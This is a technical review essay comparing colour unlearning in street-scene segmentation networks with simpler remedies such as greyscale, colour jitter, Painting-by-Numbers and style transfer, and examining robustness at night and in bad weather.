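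How much accuracy a network loses by unlearning colour depends on what "colour" includes. In Mütze and colleagues' experiments, DeepLabV3 lost only one point of mIoU without hue and saturation, but 5.3 without brightness. The eight-level labels cover both. A bias head that predicted only hue would risk removing less of the useful information, but would also protect the network less against inverted images.

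### The cost of features that reveal nothing

Research on adapting networks to new conditions offers a more general argument against complete removal. A common approach in that field is to make the features from the old and new conditions indistinguishable. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves that this, together with a low error under the old conditions, doesn't guarantee a low error under the new ones. It also gives a lower bound on the combined error that holds for every algorithm. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) explains that when the classes occur in different proportions under the two conditions, this bound rises as the features match better.

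Suppose, for example, that vegetation covers 40% of the pixels in a leafy suburb and 10% in a city centre. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both places, the network must label the same share of pixels as vegetation in both. Whatever that share is, the two error rates add up to at least 30 percentage points. If it is 40%, for instance, at least 30% of the city-centre pixels are wrong.

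The same argument applies to colour, with bright and dark pixels in place of the two districts. Suppose half of all bright pixels are sky but only 1% of dark ones are. If the features contain no information about brightness, the network must label the same share of each group as sky, so its error rates on the two groups add up to at least 49 percentage points. Recognising the sky by its shape or position doesn't help, because a correct "sky" label would itself indicate that the pixel is probably bright.

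Removing all colour information from the features is incompatible with good segmentation. The unlearned network in *Just Drive* segmented the sky in ordinary images with an IoU of 86.0%. Its predictions alone provide a good deal of information about where the bright pixels are, and the features must contain at least as much information as the predictions made from them. A probe would therefore have found colour in those features even if the network had learned to recognise everything by shape.

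### Removing colour within each class

A more sensible target is the colour information that remains once the class is known. In the notation of the training objective, with Y for the class, this is

I(B; F | Y) = H(B | Y) − H(B | F, Y)

Features that meet this target can indicate that a pixel belongs to a tree, and is therefore probably green, but not whether that particular tree is green or brown. Coping with a change of season requires nearly the same thing, since the last layer should receive the same features for the same tree in July and January.

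Ordinary unlearning can push the features to hide the class as well as the colour. Suppose vegetation pixels always fall into two of the eight levels, equally often. A bias head that can use only the class has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, on these pixels. Ordinary unlearning pushes that loss towards ln 8, or 2.08, and can only raise it further by hiding the fact that the pixels are vegetation. A class-conditional version would give the bias head the correct class as an extra input, and would aim for the mix of colours typical of that class instead of equal odds. Hiding the class would then no longer help. *Just Drive* used the ordinary version.

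He et al. compared the two targets on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), and the attribute to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors often insert to treat the condition. The two are closely related, since 1,253 of the 1,423 images with a tube also showed a collapsed lung. They applied ordinary *LEACE* and their own variant, which equalises the averages separately for images with and without a collapsed lung. The table gives the AUROC for features from a network pretrained on chest X-rays.

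| | Nothing erased | Ordinary erasure | Class-conditional erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| finding a collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| finding a collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| finding a tube when the diagnosis is known, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| finding a tube when the diagnosis is known, better of a linear and a nonlinear attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

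Class-conditional erasure hid the tube about as well as ordinary erasure, but avoided about three quarters of the linear classifier's drop in performance. Ordinary erasure did the most damage to typical cases. The linear classifier's AUROC for distinguishing images with both a collapsed lung and a tube from images with neither fell from about 0.95 to 0.61. The equivalent in a street scene would be a network that can no longer recognise an ordinary green tree.

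He and colleagues also prove that, when the class and the attribute are related, no features can meet both targets for linear classifiers and still let a linear classifier predict the class. The choice between the targets matters mainly when the relation is strong. Across 85 pairs of face attributes, most of them only weakly related, the advantage of the class-conditional version was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Neither version stopped nonlinear attackers from recovering the attribute.

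Class-conditional removal doesn't penalise the network for finding the right class, but it still prevents the network from using greenness as evidence, because a greener tree would then get a higher score than a brown one. Accuracy could therefore fall where colour is the best evidence available, as with the distant traffic light.

It also needs examples that break the usual pattern. The X-ray study had only about 100 images with a tube but no collapsed lung from which to estimate what to erase in that group, so He and colleagues warn that the guarantee holds only approximately on new images. Cityscapes would provide enough labels, since it includes the class of every pixel and the colour can be computed from the images. But its team recorded no winter streets, so the training images contain few bare or snow-covered trees, which could teach a network that a tree's colour can change.

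## Do simpler remedies work better than unlearning?

Simpler remedies change the training images rather than the network. If a developer scrambles a cue while keeping the labels the same, the cue stops predicting the labels, and a network trained in the ordinary way is less likely to rely on it. One such method, which blends random class colours into the images, has made networks far more tolerant of altered colours with almost no drawback. Plain colour jitter has worked less well than its popularity suggests.

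### Greyscale and colour jitter

The most direct remedy for reliance on hue is to convert every image to greyscale, in training and in use. This lowered the score of Mütze and colleagues' network by only about one point on ordinary streets.

Stelling and Atapour-Abarghouei trained greyscale versions of DeepLabV3 and SegNet, but published only loss curves for them. As they had expected, the unlearned networks reached a lower loss than the greyscale ones. The curves don't show how the greyscale networks would have scored in jitter, rain or fog, where a comparison with unlearning would have been most useful.

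Converting images to greyscale does not protect a network against changes in brightness. The weights in the conversion formula add up to 1, so inverting a colour image changes its grey value Y to 255 − Y, and the network receives a photographic negative. Hosseini and colleagues' greyscale traffic-sign classifier failed on negatives about as badly as their colour classifier.

Random changes to the training images work differently, because colour stays available but becomes unreliable. Suppose half the images in the earlier toy example of vegetation and road lose their colour. On those images only the shape weight can reduce the error, so it keeps growing. It has to reach 4.6 for 99% certainty on a grey image, compared with 0.5 when every image had colour. But grey images contain no misleading colours, so nothing lowers the colour weight, and a misleading colour still pulls the score the wrong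 way. Jitter that rotates hues produces some misleading colours, which lower the colour weight.

The best measurements of jitter on street scenes come from Schwonberg, El Bouazati and colleagues (2023), in *Augmentation-based Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation*. They trained DeepLabV2, a predecessor of DeepLabV3, on SYNTHIA and tested it on real Cityscapes images, scoring the 16 classes the two datasets share. They applied each augmentation to a random half of the images, at its software library's default strength. The table gives mIoU in per cent. The first column is for the version of the network that did best on SYNTHIA's validation images, and the second is for the version that did best on Cityscapes itself.

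| Training images | Cityscapes, chosen on SYNTHIA | Cityscapes, chosen on Cityscapes | SYNTHIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| resized only | 29.3 | 29.6 | 45.9 |
| random crops | 35.4 | 35.7 | 60.3 |
| crops and colour jitter | 34.2 | 35.0 | 61.2 |
| crops and greyscale | 34.2 | 35.4 | 60.6 |
| crops and Gaussian blur | 37.0 | 37.9 | 60.7 |

Jitter and greyscale each lowered the score on real streets by 1.2 points, while cropping, which has nothing to do with colour, raised it by 6.1. The 1.2-point loss may be noise, since the paper's score for random crops is 0.7 points lower in another comparison, at 34.7%. Its results for jitter are also identical in all three columns to those for changing only brightness and contrast, so one set may be a copying error. Jitter probably made no measurable difference.

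This doesn't rule out a benefit on Cityscapes. SYNTHIA already has varied lighting, so a network trained on it has less to gain from more variety, and real streets differ from rendered ones in many ways besides colour. Schwonberg and colleagues add that cropping may have hidden any further improvement, and that they didn't try stronger settings.

They also trained DAFormer, a transformer based on SegFormer. It scored 42.6% with random crops, 42.1% with resized crops and jitter, and 44.2% with blur added to the jitter. Choosing the jittered network's best version on Cityscapes would have raised its score from 42.1% to 45.7%. This 3.6-point difference, which comes from the choice of version alone, is larger than every gain in *Just Drive* except the one under inversion.

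The learning rate mattered even more. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.0007 lowered DAFormer's score on Cityscapes from 42.5% to 34.4%, although its score on SYNTHIA fell by only 1.3 points. Schwonberg and colleagues suspect that a high learning rate overwrites the features learned from ImageNet's real photographs. *Just Drive* also started from ImageNet weights and used a rate of 0.001. The networks differ, so the same rate may not have the same effect, but repeating the training at a lower rate would be another easy control.

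Colour changes give a slightly better result with real training images. *Modeling Camera Effects to Improve Visual Learning from Synthetic Data* (2018) reports on a car detector trained on Cityscapes and tested on KITTI, another set of real street scenes. Random colour shifts in training raised its average precision, the usual score for detectors, from 79.1 to 80.2. Adding sensor noise raised it to 80.7. However, detection is a different task from segmentation, and no one appears to have published a test of how a segmentation network trained with colour shifts performs on greyscale or inverted street images.

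### Painting-by-Numbers

A stronger way to make colour unreliable uses the labels. Kamann, Güssefeld and colleagues (2020), in *Increasing the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models with Painting-by-Numbers*, give every class in an image a random colour and paint the label mask with it. They then blend the painted mask into the photograph:

blended = α · painted + (1 − α) · original

With α = 0.8 and a random road colour of (200, 30, 90), a grey road pixel of (110, 110, 110) becomes (182, 46, 94), and a slightly lighter pixel beside it, at (120, 120, 120), becomes (184, 48, 96). The difference between them shrinks from 10 to 2 in each channel, so the texture fades. The road's colour becomes mostly arbitrary and can differ from one image to the next.

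Kamann and colleagues alter exactly half of the images in each batch. They draw a new α for each altered image, between 0.70 and 0.99 for some networks and between 0.50 and 0.99 for others. The method needs no extra images and lengthens training by 2.5%.

They tested DeepLabV3+ with five encoders on Cityscapes validation images with 16 kinds of corruption, most at five levels of severity. The table shows mIoU for the ResNet-50 encoder.

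| Test images | Ordinary training | Painting-by-Numbers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| unaltered | 76.6 | 76.1 | −0.5 |
| changed saturation | 41.7 | 60.5 | +18.8 |
| changed brightness | 59.8 | 68.8 | +9.0 |
| reduced contrast | 52.7 | 64.2 | +11.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 10.7 | 35.7 | +25.0 |
| fog | 56.2 | 61.0 | +4.8 |
| defocus blur | 55.2 | 53.5 | −1.7 |
| JPEG compression | 23.4 | 21.3 | −2.1 |
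| snow | 12.9 | 10.6 | −2.3 |
| average of all 16 corruptions | 37.1 | 46.0 | +8.9 |

The saturation test is the closest to the recoloured images in *Just Drive*. All five encoders gained between 17 and 23 points on it, whereas unlearning gained 1.3 points in greyscale. The alterations and baselines differ, so the gains aren't strictly comparable, but a difference this large is hard to explain by the choice of test.

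The noise result deserves less weight, because Kamann and colleagues chose the range of α by testing on Gaussian noise. The method didn't help against blur or JPEG compression, which they say is because both damage outlines. The snow result is a bad sign for winter driving, though artificial snow hides parts of the scene as well as changing its colours.

Two of their variants did not make the network more robust to corruption. In the first, they replaced half of the images with fully painted masks (α = 1). The network did well on both photographs and masks, but they suspect that it learned two separate tasks. Blending presumably prevents this by combining the photograph and the mask in one image. In the second, they painted each class in its average real colour, which removed texture just as well but left colour a reliable guide to the class. The random colours therefore seem essential, which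 suggests that much of the benefit comes from breaking the link between colour and class.

To find out which cues the trained network used, Kamann and colleagues replaced one class at a time with a flat patch of its average colour and measured what share of that class's pixels the network still found. For cars, the share rose from 24.5% with ordinary training to 78.6% with Painting-by-Numbers, and for sidewalks it rose from 21.1% to 53.8%. For buildings, it fell from 88.9% to 51.2%. They attribute the gain for cars to their distinctive shape and the loss for buildings to their lack of one.

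When vegetation was painted in its own average colour, the two networks found only 1.4% and 1.8% of it. Green may help a network recognise a tree, as the greyscale results in *Just Drive* suggested, but it isn't enough without the texture of leaves or twigs.

### Training on smoothed images

Another approach removes texture and keeps colour. In *Reducing Texture Bias of Deep Neural Networks via Edge Enhancing Diffusion*, Heinert, Rottmann and colleagues (2024) ran the EED filter over the Cityscapes training images and trained DeepLabV3+ from scratch on the result. Their version of the filter also averages edge directions over a small neighbourhood, which prevents circular blotches in the smoothed image. They used 14 classes and averaged three networks for each set-up.

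| Trained on | Ordinary images | Mildly smoothed | Strongly smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary images | 72.6 | 19.5 | 9.6 |
| mildly smoothed images | 57.9 | 56.6 | 51.0 |
| strongly smoothed images | 51.6 | 50.5 | 47.6 |
| a mixture | 70.2 | 54.5 | 47.2 |

The networks trained only on smoothed images learned to rely so little on texture that restoring it made almost no difference, but they lost about 15 or 21 points on ordinary images. Walls lost the most, but small objects also lost a lot, because the filter tends to erase their faint borders. After training on strongly smoothed images, IoU on ordinary ones fell from 51.5% to 10.7% for walls, from 62.6% to 23.0% for traffic lights and from 82.2% to 56.2% for people, but only from 97.4% to 92.7% for road.

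Training on the mixture gives a much better trade-off. Four fifths of its images were ordinary, and the rest were filtered at four strengths. The network lost 2.4 points on ordinary images and gained 34.9 on mildly smoothed ones. Part of that gain came from having trained on similar images.

Training networks to ignore texture also didn't help in a new environment. On scenes from the CARLA simulator, networks trained on ordinary Cityscapes images scored 48.9%, those trained on mildly smoothed images scored 32.5%, and those trained on the mixture scored 44.5%. Heinert and colleagues had expected that texture might mislead networks moved between real and simulated streets, but it was useful in both. They note that shapes also differ between the two, since CARLA's objects are more angular.

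Smoothing removes texture but keeps colour, so it doesn't remedy a network's reliance on colour and may increase it.

### Restyling the street cell by cell

Style transfer changes texture and colour together. Hamscher, Heinert and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness*, repainted Cityscapes in the styles of paintings from a collection of 79,433. Their method, adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN), passes the street image c and the painting s through the first layers of a pretrained network f. It then swaps the statistics of each feature map:

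z = σ(f(s)) · (f(c) − μ(f(c))) / σ(f(c)) + μ(f(s))

Here μ and σ are a map's mean and standard deviation. A decoder turns the result z back into an image. Suppose one map of the street has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, and the painting's map has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10. A response of 90 in the street is two standard deviations above the mean, so it becomes 30 + 2 · 10, or 50. A response of 40 becomes 25. The strongest responses stay in the same places, which preserves the layout of the street, but the map's mean and standard deviation now match the painting's.

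Hamscher and colleagues restyled training images using either one painting for the whole image or a different one for each of 4, 8, 16 or 32 Voronoi cells. In some training sets with 16 cells per image, they restyled only 25%, 50% or 75% of the cells. They trained DeepLabV3+ and SegFormer-B1 from scratch three times on each set. The table gives average mIoU and the shape-bias score.

| Network and training images | Ordinary images | Smoothed images | Shuffled images | Shape-bias score |
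|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+, ordinary | 74.4 | 19.9 | 29.8 | 0.48 |
| DeepLabV3+, one style per image | 59.9 | 32.9 | 13.8 | 0.77 |
| DeepLabV3+, 16 cells | 63.4 | 41.4 | 15.9 | 0.79 |
| DeepLabV3+, half of 16 cells | 71.1 | 28.5 | 20.8 | 0.66 |
| SegFormer, ordinary | 67.8 | 32.5 | 24.5 | 0.65 |
| SegFormer, one style per image | 59.2 | 43.5 | 14.5 | 0.81 |
| SegFormer, 16 cells | 56.7 | 39.0 | 15.2 | 0.78 |

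Restyling all 16 cells doubled DeepLabV3+'s score on smoothed images. The network was not trained on smoothed images in this case, so the gain is more convincing than the one from training on them. But the score on ordinary images fell by 11 points, with the largest losses for rare classes. IoU fell from 82.8% to 56.6% for buses and from 59.7% to 33.9% for motorcycles, but by only 2 points for cars. Restyling half of the cells lowered the overall score on ordinary images by 3.3 points and kept part of the benefit.

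More cells helped the convolutional network but not the transformer, which did best with one or four styles per image. More cells also slow the restyling, from 0.16 seconds per image with a single style to 4.1 seconds with 16 cells, or about 3.4 hours for the whole Cityscapes training set. Developers need to restyle the images only once, before training.

Hamscher and colleagues then corrupted the validation images with noise, blur, low contrast and similar changes, and measured what share of its ordinary score each network kept. For DeepLabV3+ the share rose from 27.1% to 53.9% with 16 cells. Multiplied by the ordinary scores, this means an average of about 34% on corrupted images instead of 20%, so the gain is real even after allowing for the lower starting point. For SegFormer the share rose from 32.5% to 57.8% with four cells. (The figure of 32.5% matches SegFormer's mIoU on smoothed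 images to two decimal places, so it may be a copying error.)

None of these corruptions changes hue. Restyling plausibly makes a network rely less on colour, since each painting has different colours, but only a test on recoloured street images could confirm that.

They also tried adversarial attacks, which change an image very slightly in a way calculated to cause mistakes. The fast gradient sign method uses a single step:

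x′ = x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x)

The one-step attack shifts every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss L. Restyled training increased the share of pixel accuracy that survived an attack by up to 58%, apparently a relative change. DeepLabV3+ did best when only 25% or 50% of the cells had been restyled. One-step attacks are weak, and a network that withstands them may still fail against an attack that takes many small steps. When the attack aimed for a particular wrong class, SegFormer's accuracy rose as ε grew. Hamscher and colleagues think the step may have overshot.

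### Does shape explain the gains?

Restyling raises both the shape-bias score and robustness. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, tested whether greater shape bias causes the gain in robustness, using image classification. They trained ResNet-18 networks on 20 ImageNet classes, adding altered images that encouraged the use of shape in different ways. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on ordinary photographs. The table shows how many of 100 cue-conflict images each network classified by shape or by texture, and its average accuracy over 15 kinds of corruption.

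| Altered training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| restyled photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| restyled edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| edge maps, then restyled photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| restyled edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps made the network favour shape more than training on restyled photographs did, but its robustness fell slightly. The most robust network was among those that gave the fewest shape answers. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that variety in the training images produces the robustness and that shape bias is mostly a by-product. They think the best variations change an image's appearance strongly but keep it close to a natural photograph. Similarly, Kamann and colleagues' networks became robust only when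 trained on blended images, not on pure masks.

Another of their experiments suggests that an ordinary network already has useful features but gives them too little weight. They adjusted only the learned scale and shift in a trained network's normalisation layers, using blurred photographs. The network's accuracy on such photographs rose from 43.0% to 77.3%.

The street-scene results partly fit this account. Hamscher and colleagues also trained DeepLabV3+ on smoothed images, and its shape-bias score of 0.84 was higher than that of any network trained on restyled images. This score overstates its shape bias, because half of it comes from a test on smoothed images. Yet the network's robustness to corruption improved only slightly, and it was the most vulnerable to attacks. Shape may still contribute to robustness, because the two rose together among the networks trained on restyled images,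 and segmentation needs outlines more than classification does.

Why a method works matters little to a developer, but it matters more for unlearning. Unlearning adds no variety to the images, so it can help only if reliance on colour is the real problem.

### Learning texture well

In *Texture Learning Domain Randomization for Domain Generalized Segmentation*, Kim, Kim and Kim (2023) question whether a network should unlearn texture at all. (They are a different group from the Kims who developed bias unlearning.) Road, sidewalk and grass verge have similar outlines and lie next to each other, so a network that ignores their surfaces can hardly tell them apart. They argue that a network should learn texture in a form that still works when conditions change. Their definition of texture includes the overall distribution of colours, so the argument covers colour too.

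Their method trains on each image from *Grand Theft Auto V* twice, once as it is and once in the style of a random photograph. Two further penalties compare textures, which the method describes by a Gram matrix:

Gᵢⱼ = Fᵢ · Fⱼ

Fᵢ lists the responses of filter i at every position, and its dot product with Fⱼ is large when filters i and j respond in the same places. If both filters respond (1, 0, 1) at three positions, the product is 2, and it is still 2 if both respond (0, 1, 1). The matrix therefore records which patterns occur together but not where they occur, so it discards the shape of objects.

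The first penalty keeps the network's Gram matrices close to those of a frozen ImageNet network, to prevent the network from relying too heavily on the game's textures. The second makes the texture of a restyled image resemble that of the photograph used as its style source. The table shows mIoU for DeepLabV3+ with a ResNet-101 encoder on two sets of real street images.

| Training | Cityscapes | Mapillary |
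|---|---|---|
| original game images only | 36.1 | 30.9 |
| restyled images only | 39.5 | 43.5 |
| both | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| both, with the two texture penalties | 47.6 | 48.8 |

Training on restyled images alone worked better than training on the originals. The case for suppressing texture predicts this, but not the further 4.1 points gained on Cityscapes by adding the originals back. The full method labelled 71.1% of sidewalk pixels correctly, compared with 54.1% for the network trained only on restyled images, but it also mistook more road for sidewalk (10.1% instead of 4.2%).

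There is only limited evidence that texture produced these gains. Kim and colleagues estimated the share of each layer that encodes texture, and it rose by less than two percentage points in every layer. Original images also restore natural colours and fine outlines, which could explain some of the improvement. Buses improved from 40.3% to 69.7%, a larger gain than for sidewalks, even though they differ from cars in shape as well as surface.

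Their argument doesn't explain why the unlearned network in *Just Drive* did worse on flat surfaces. Road and sidewalk both belong to the flat category, so confusing one with the other can't lower that category's score. The network must have confused flat surfaces with something else, such as buildings or grass.

The experimental results agree more than the arguments do. Kamann and colleagues, Heinert and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues all got good results by keeping ordinary images in the training mix, and Hamscher and colleagues found that restyling half of the cells was a good compromise. In each case, cues were unreliable in some images or regions, but the network could still learn from them in others.

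### No common test

No shared benchmark compares colour unlearning with any of these methods. *Just Drive* suggests combining unlearning with Painting-by-Numbers, but leaves open whether Painting-by-Numbers would add to the benefit of unlearning or make it unnecessary. Based on the published results, Painting-by-Numbers is the better method to try first. It is simpler and was tested with five encoders, and its baselines score 73% to 78% on ordinary images, compared with 58.5% in *Just Drive*.

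The table shows how many points of mIoU each method gained or lost compared with ordinary training in the same study. The sizes of these changes can't be used to rank the methods, because some methods were tested on alterations much like those they had been trained on, and others were tested on new streets.

| Method | Source | What it needs | Tested on | Change there | Change on ordinary images |
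|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| colour unlearning | Stelling and Atapour-Abarghouei | a second head and colour labels computed from the images | recoloured Cityscapes | +1.3 greyscale, +5.2 inverted | +0.3 |
| greyscale throughout | Mütze and colleagues | conversion of every image | greyscale Cityscapes | not measured | −1.0 |
| colour jitter | Schwonberg and colleagues | random colour changes | SYNTHIA to Cityscapes | −1.2 | +0.9 |
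| Painting-by-Numbers, ResNet-50 | Kamann and colleagues | label masks | 16 corruptions of Cityscapes | +8.9 on average, +18.8 for saturation | −0.5 |
| mixture with smoothed images | Heinert and colleagues | a slow filter, run once | mildly smoothed Cityscapes | +34.9 | −2.4 |
| restyling all of 16 cells, DeepLabV3+ | Hamscher and colleagues | paintings and a style network | corrupted Cityscapes | about +14 | −11.0 |
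| texture learning | Kim and colleagues | style photographs and a frozen ImageNet network | *Grand Theft Auto V* to Cityscapes | +11.5 | not reported |

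## Do the gains hold in real darkness, bad weather and other seasons?

The gains hold only partly. Converting images to greyscale nearly tripled one network's score on real night streets, but only to 22%. The largest network in the same study scored 56% on ordinary colour images and lost accuracy when given only local contrast in grey. *Just Drive* tested colour unlearning itself on recoloured images and artificial rain and fog, but there appears to be no published test of it on a real night or winter.

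### What real conditions do to an image

Recolouring applies one rule to every pixel and mostly leaves the edges in a street scene where they were, but night removes information. The number of photons a pixel collects varies at random by about the square root of the average. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons by day has a random error of 100, or 1%. If it collects 100 at night, the error is 10, or 10%, which can hide the difference between a dark coat and the wall behind it. Headlights also saturate parts of the image, and street lamps tint whatever they light.

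Snow covers road, sidewalk and grass in the same white, so it can hide their colour, their texture and the line of the kerb all at once. Trees also lose their leaves in winter, which changes their shape and texture, so even a network that had completely unlearned its reliance on green would have to handle those changes.

In *Improved Robustness from Biologically Inspired Sparse Contrast Representations*, Stracke, Nimmermann and colleagues (2025) converted street images to grey, subtracted a blurred copy, and counted how many of the remaining values were close to zero. This gives a rough measure of how these conditions differ. The share was 58% in Cityscapes. It was higher at night (72%) and in fog (67%), because both reduce contrast, but lower in snow (51%), perhaps because dark objects stand out against white. No single alteration of daylight images could imitate all of these changes.

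The images came from ACDC (the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences) and Dark Zurich, two datasets that researchers now commonly use for such tests. ACDC has real street scenes in fog, rain and snow and at night, and Dark Zurich has street scenes at night. Researchers can train a network on Cityscapes and test it directly on either dataset.

In 2019, Larsson and colleagues published pairs of images that show the same places in different seasons, with matching points marked in both. A network should give both points of a match the same label, and researchers can test or train for this without labelling the images by hand. However, only things that stay in place can be matched across seasons, so the pairs are useful for buildings and roads but not for pedestrians.

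### Cancelling the strength of the light

Lengyel and colleagues proposed a colour-invariant first layer in 2021 to make networks more tolerant of changes in lighting, and reported that it helped networks trained on daytime images to work at night. Ju's bachelor's thesis, *Color Invariant Convolution for semantic segmentation*, which Lengyel supervised, describes the layer and tests it again.

The layer converts red, green and blue into an overall intensity E and two colour signals, E_λ and E_λλ, which roughly contrast yellow with blue and red with green. It then computes

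W = √( (E_x/E)² + (E_λx/E)² + (E_λλx/E)² + the same three terms for y )

where the subscripts x and y mean the rate of change across and down the image. W is therefore large at edges and zero on plain surfaces, whatever their colour. A logarithm and a rescaling follow, and training adjusts how much the layer blurs the image before it looks for edges.

Dividing by E cancels the strength of the light. If the intensity at a kerb is 100 and changes by 20 from one pixel to the next, E_x/E is 0.2. When the light falls to a fifth, the intensity is 20, the change is 4, and the ratio is still 0.2. But the layer also amplifies noise in dim images. A random sensor error of 2 units adds 0.02 to the ratio in the bright image and 0.1 in the dim one.

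Ju trained on 200 Cityscapes images and tested on a set of real night drives. When the training included no night images, the layer raised mIoU from 23.7% to 24.6%. IoU rose from 42% to 52% for sidewalks but fell from 42% to 35% for people. Ju then tried the layer with a method that also learns from unlabelled night images, and it lowered mIoU from 30.3% to 22.8%. About a third of that loss came from the sky, whose IoU fell from 73% to 26%. According to Ju, the network had learned from the night images that the sky can be black, and the layer discarded that information.

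This is weak evidence against the layer, because Ju ran each set-up once, left most settings untuned and used a training set so small that several classes scored zero throughout. But it does show that the layer doesn't always bring the benefit Lengyel and colleagues found, and that a fixed rule for ignoring colour can hinder learning from the right images.

### Greyscale and local contrast

Stracke and colleagues used subtraction instead of division. They blur the image d times in a row with a small averaging filter and subtract the average of the blurred versions from the original:

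z = y⁰ − (1/d) · Σᵢ yⁱ

Here y⁰ is the original, yⁱ is the version after i rounds of blurring, and d is 5. With a single round of blurring in one dimension, the row 100, 100, 100, 40, 40, 40 becomes 0, 0, +20, −20, 0, 0 (ignoring the ends of the row). Adding 50 to every pixel, as a uniform haze might, does not change the result. Halving the light halves the result, so this measure shrinks in the dark, unlike Ju's ratio.

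They trained five networks on Cityscapes with this input and averaged three runs of each. For three of the five, they also tested greyscale without the subtraction. The table gives mIoU in per cent for four of the networks. InternImage is a very large convolutional encoder, which they combined with Mask2Former's decoder.

| Network | Cityscapes, colour | ACDC night, colour | ACDC night, greyscale | ACDC night, grey contrast | All of ACDC, colour | All of ACDC, grey contrast |
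|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+ | 66.7 | 8.0 | 21.9 | 19.8 | 23.6 | 32.8 |
| SegFormer-B0 | 73.9 | 15.8 | 23.9 | 22.8 | 41.1 | 38.0 |
| Mask2Former, ResNet-50 | 77.4 | 19.7 | – | 28.5 | 42.1 | 46.8 |
| InternImage | 86.0 | 55.6 | – | 49.8 | 72.0 | 67.9 |

DeepLabV3+ scored 8.0% at night, less than the 10.1% that guessing from pixel position achieves on Cityscapes. Converting the images to greyscale raised the night score by 14 points. On ordinary streets, one version of the conversion barely lowered the score and another lowered it by about 3 points. Of all the results on real images, this is the best argument for the aim of colour unlearning, because it suggests that the colours of a night street mislead a network trained by day. Averaging three channels also reduces sensor noise, however, which may explain some of the gain. The result also doesn't show that special training is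 needed, since greyscale conversion takes one line of code.

At night, adding contrast extraction to greyscale did not improve results. Contrast extraction does seem to be an alternative to greyscale, since DeepLabV3+ did equally well, at 19.8%, when the researchers kept the red, green and blue channels and extracted contrast from each. Either step removes the scene's overall tint, which may be why they help.

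The DeepLabV3+ result looks better than it is, because the baseline was weak and the benefit didn't extend to every network or every kind of weather. The baseline scored ten points below the 76.6% that Kamann and colleagues reached on Cityscapes with an encoder of the same depth. With grey contrast, SegFormer gained 7 points at night but lost 5 on ordinary streets, 11 in fog, 7 in rain and 8 in snow.

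InternImage's score fell in all conditions, including night, when it dropped by almost 6 points on ACDC and almost 8 on Dark Zurich. The paper's abstract describes the improvement in challenging light as consistent, but InternImage, the best network in the paper, got worse.

In a side experiment, Stracke and colleagues took networks trained on the contrast images and set the weakest 70% of the values to zero at test time. With colour contrast as input, DeepLabV3+ fell from 66.6% to 62.9% on Cityscapes, and InternImage only from 84.8% to 84.6%. After training on such images, these networks evidently need little beyond the strongest 30% of contrasts, which are mostly outlines and bold markings.

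### Matching feature statistics across styles

Other methods, like *RobustNet*, leave the input unchanged and regulate the statistics of the features. The idea is that an image's style (its colours, light and texture) affects which filters respond together. In *Style Blind Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation*, Ahn, Yang and colleagues first rescale every filter's responses to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The covariance of two filters is then the average product of their responses. If one filter responds (1, 1, −1, −1) at four positions and another responds (1, −1, 1, −1), the average product is 0. If a redder version of the street changes the second filter's responses to (1, 1, −1, −1), the average product becomes 1.

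Whitening pushes all such products between different filters towards zero. This removes style but may also remove content, since filters for wheels and bumpers should respond together when a car is present. *RobustNet*'s selective whitening therefore suppresses only the products that are sensitive to style changes.

Ahn and colleagues' own method, BlindNet, passes an image and a restyled copy through the encoder and penalises differences between the two sets of products, rather than suppressing any products. A second penalty applies when a filter responds in different places in the two versions, which discourages the network from reducing those differences by discarding content.

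BlindNet also trains the decoder on pairs of pixels. It pulls the features of a pixel in the restyled copy towards those of the same pixel in the original, and pushes them away from those of pixels in other classes. When the network mislabels a pixel, for example road as sidewalk, the training pushes that pixel's features away from those of the wrong class. The method needs no bias head or colour labels, and it doesn't make the final network larger.

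The table shows mIoU for DeepLabV3+ with a ResNet-50 encoder, trained on Cityscapes and tested on other datasets. IBN-Net is an older, simpler method that rescales some feature maps using each image's own mean and spread.

| Training | BDD100K (real) | Mapillary (real) | SYNTHIA | *Grand Theft Auto V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 45.0 | 51.7 | 23.3 | 42.6 |
| IBN-Net | 48.6 | 57.0 | 26.1 | 45.1 |
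| RobustNet | 50.7 | 58.6 | 26.2 | 45.0 |
| BlindNet | 51.8 | 60.2 | 28.5 | 48.0 |

These are solid gains on real streets that the networks had never seen, and they recur with a much smaller encoder. IBN-Net alone achieves more than half of BlindNet's gain on both real datasets, so the elaborate part of the method contributes less than the simple part. The test sets also mix places, cameras and conditions, so a 7-point gain on BDD100K could come from better handling of either American road markings or bad light. Only a separate score for night images would show which.

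BlindNet had a larger advantage when trained on game images. It scored 45.7% on Cityscapes, compared with 29.0% for ordinary training. A rendered street differs from a real one in style everywhere, so such a method has more to correct.

### From a video game to infrared streets

Stillger and colleagues achieved the largest reported gain of this kind in a near-infrared study. They trained networks on images from *Grand Theft Auto V* and tested them on real streets in Seoul, combining two treatments of the game images.

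For style adaptation, the researchers fine-tuned an image generator on a few dozen real, unlabelled infrared images and had it redraw the game images in that style. The generator used depth, surface direction and outlines from the label masks to keep objects in place. Style diversification restyles the game images with random paintings, as Hamscher and colleagues did, and then converts them to grey, so it needs no real infrared images.

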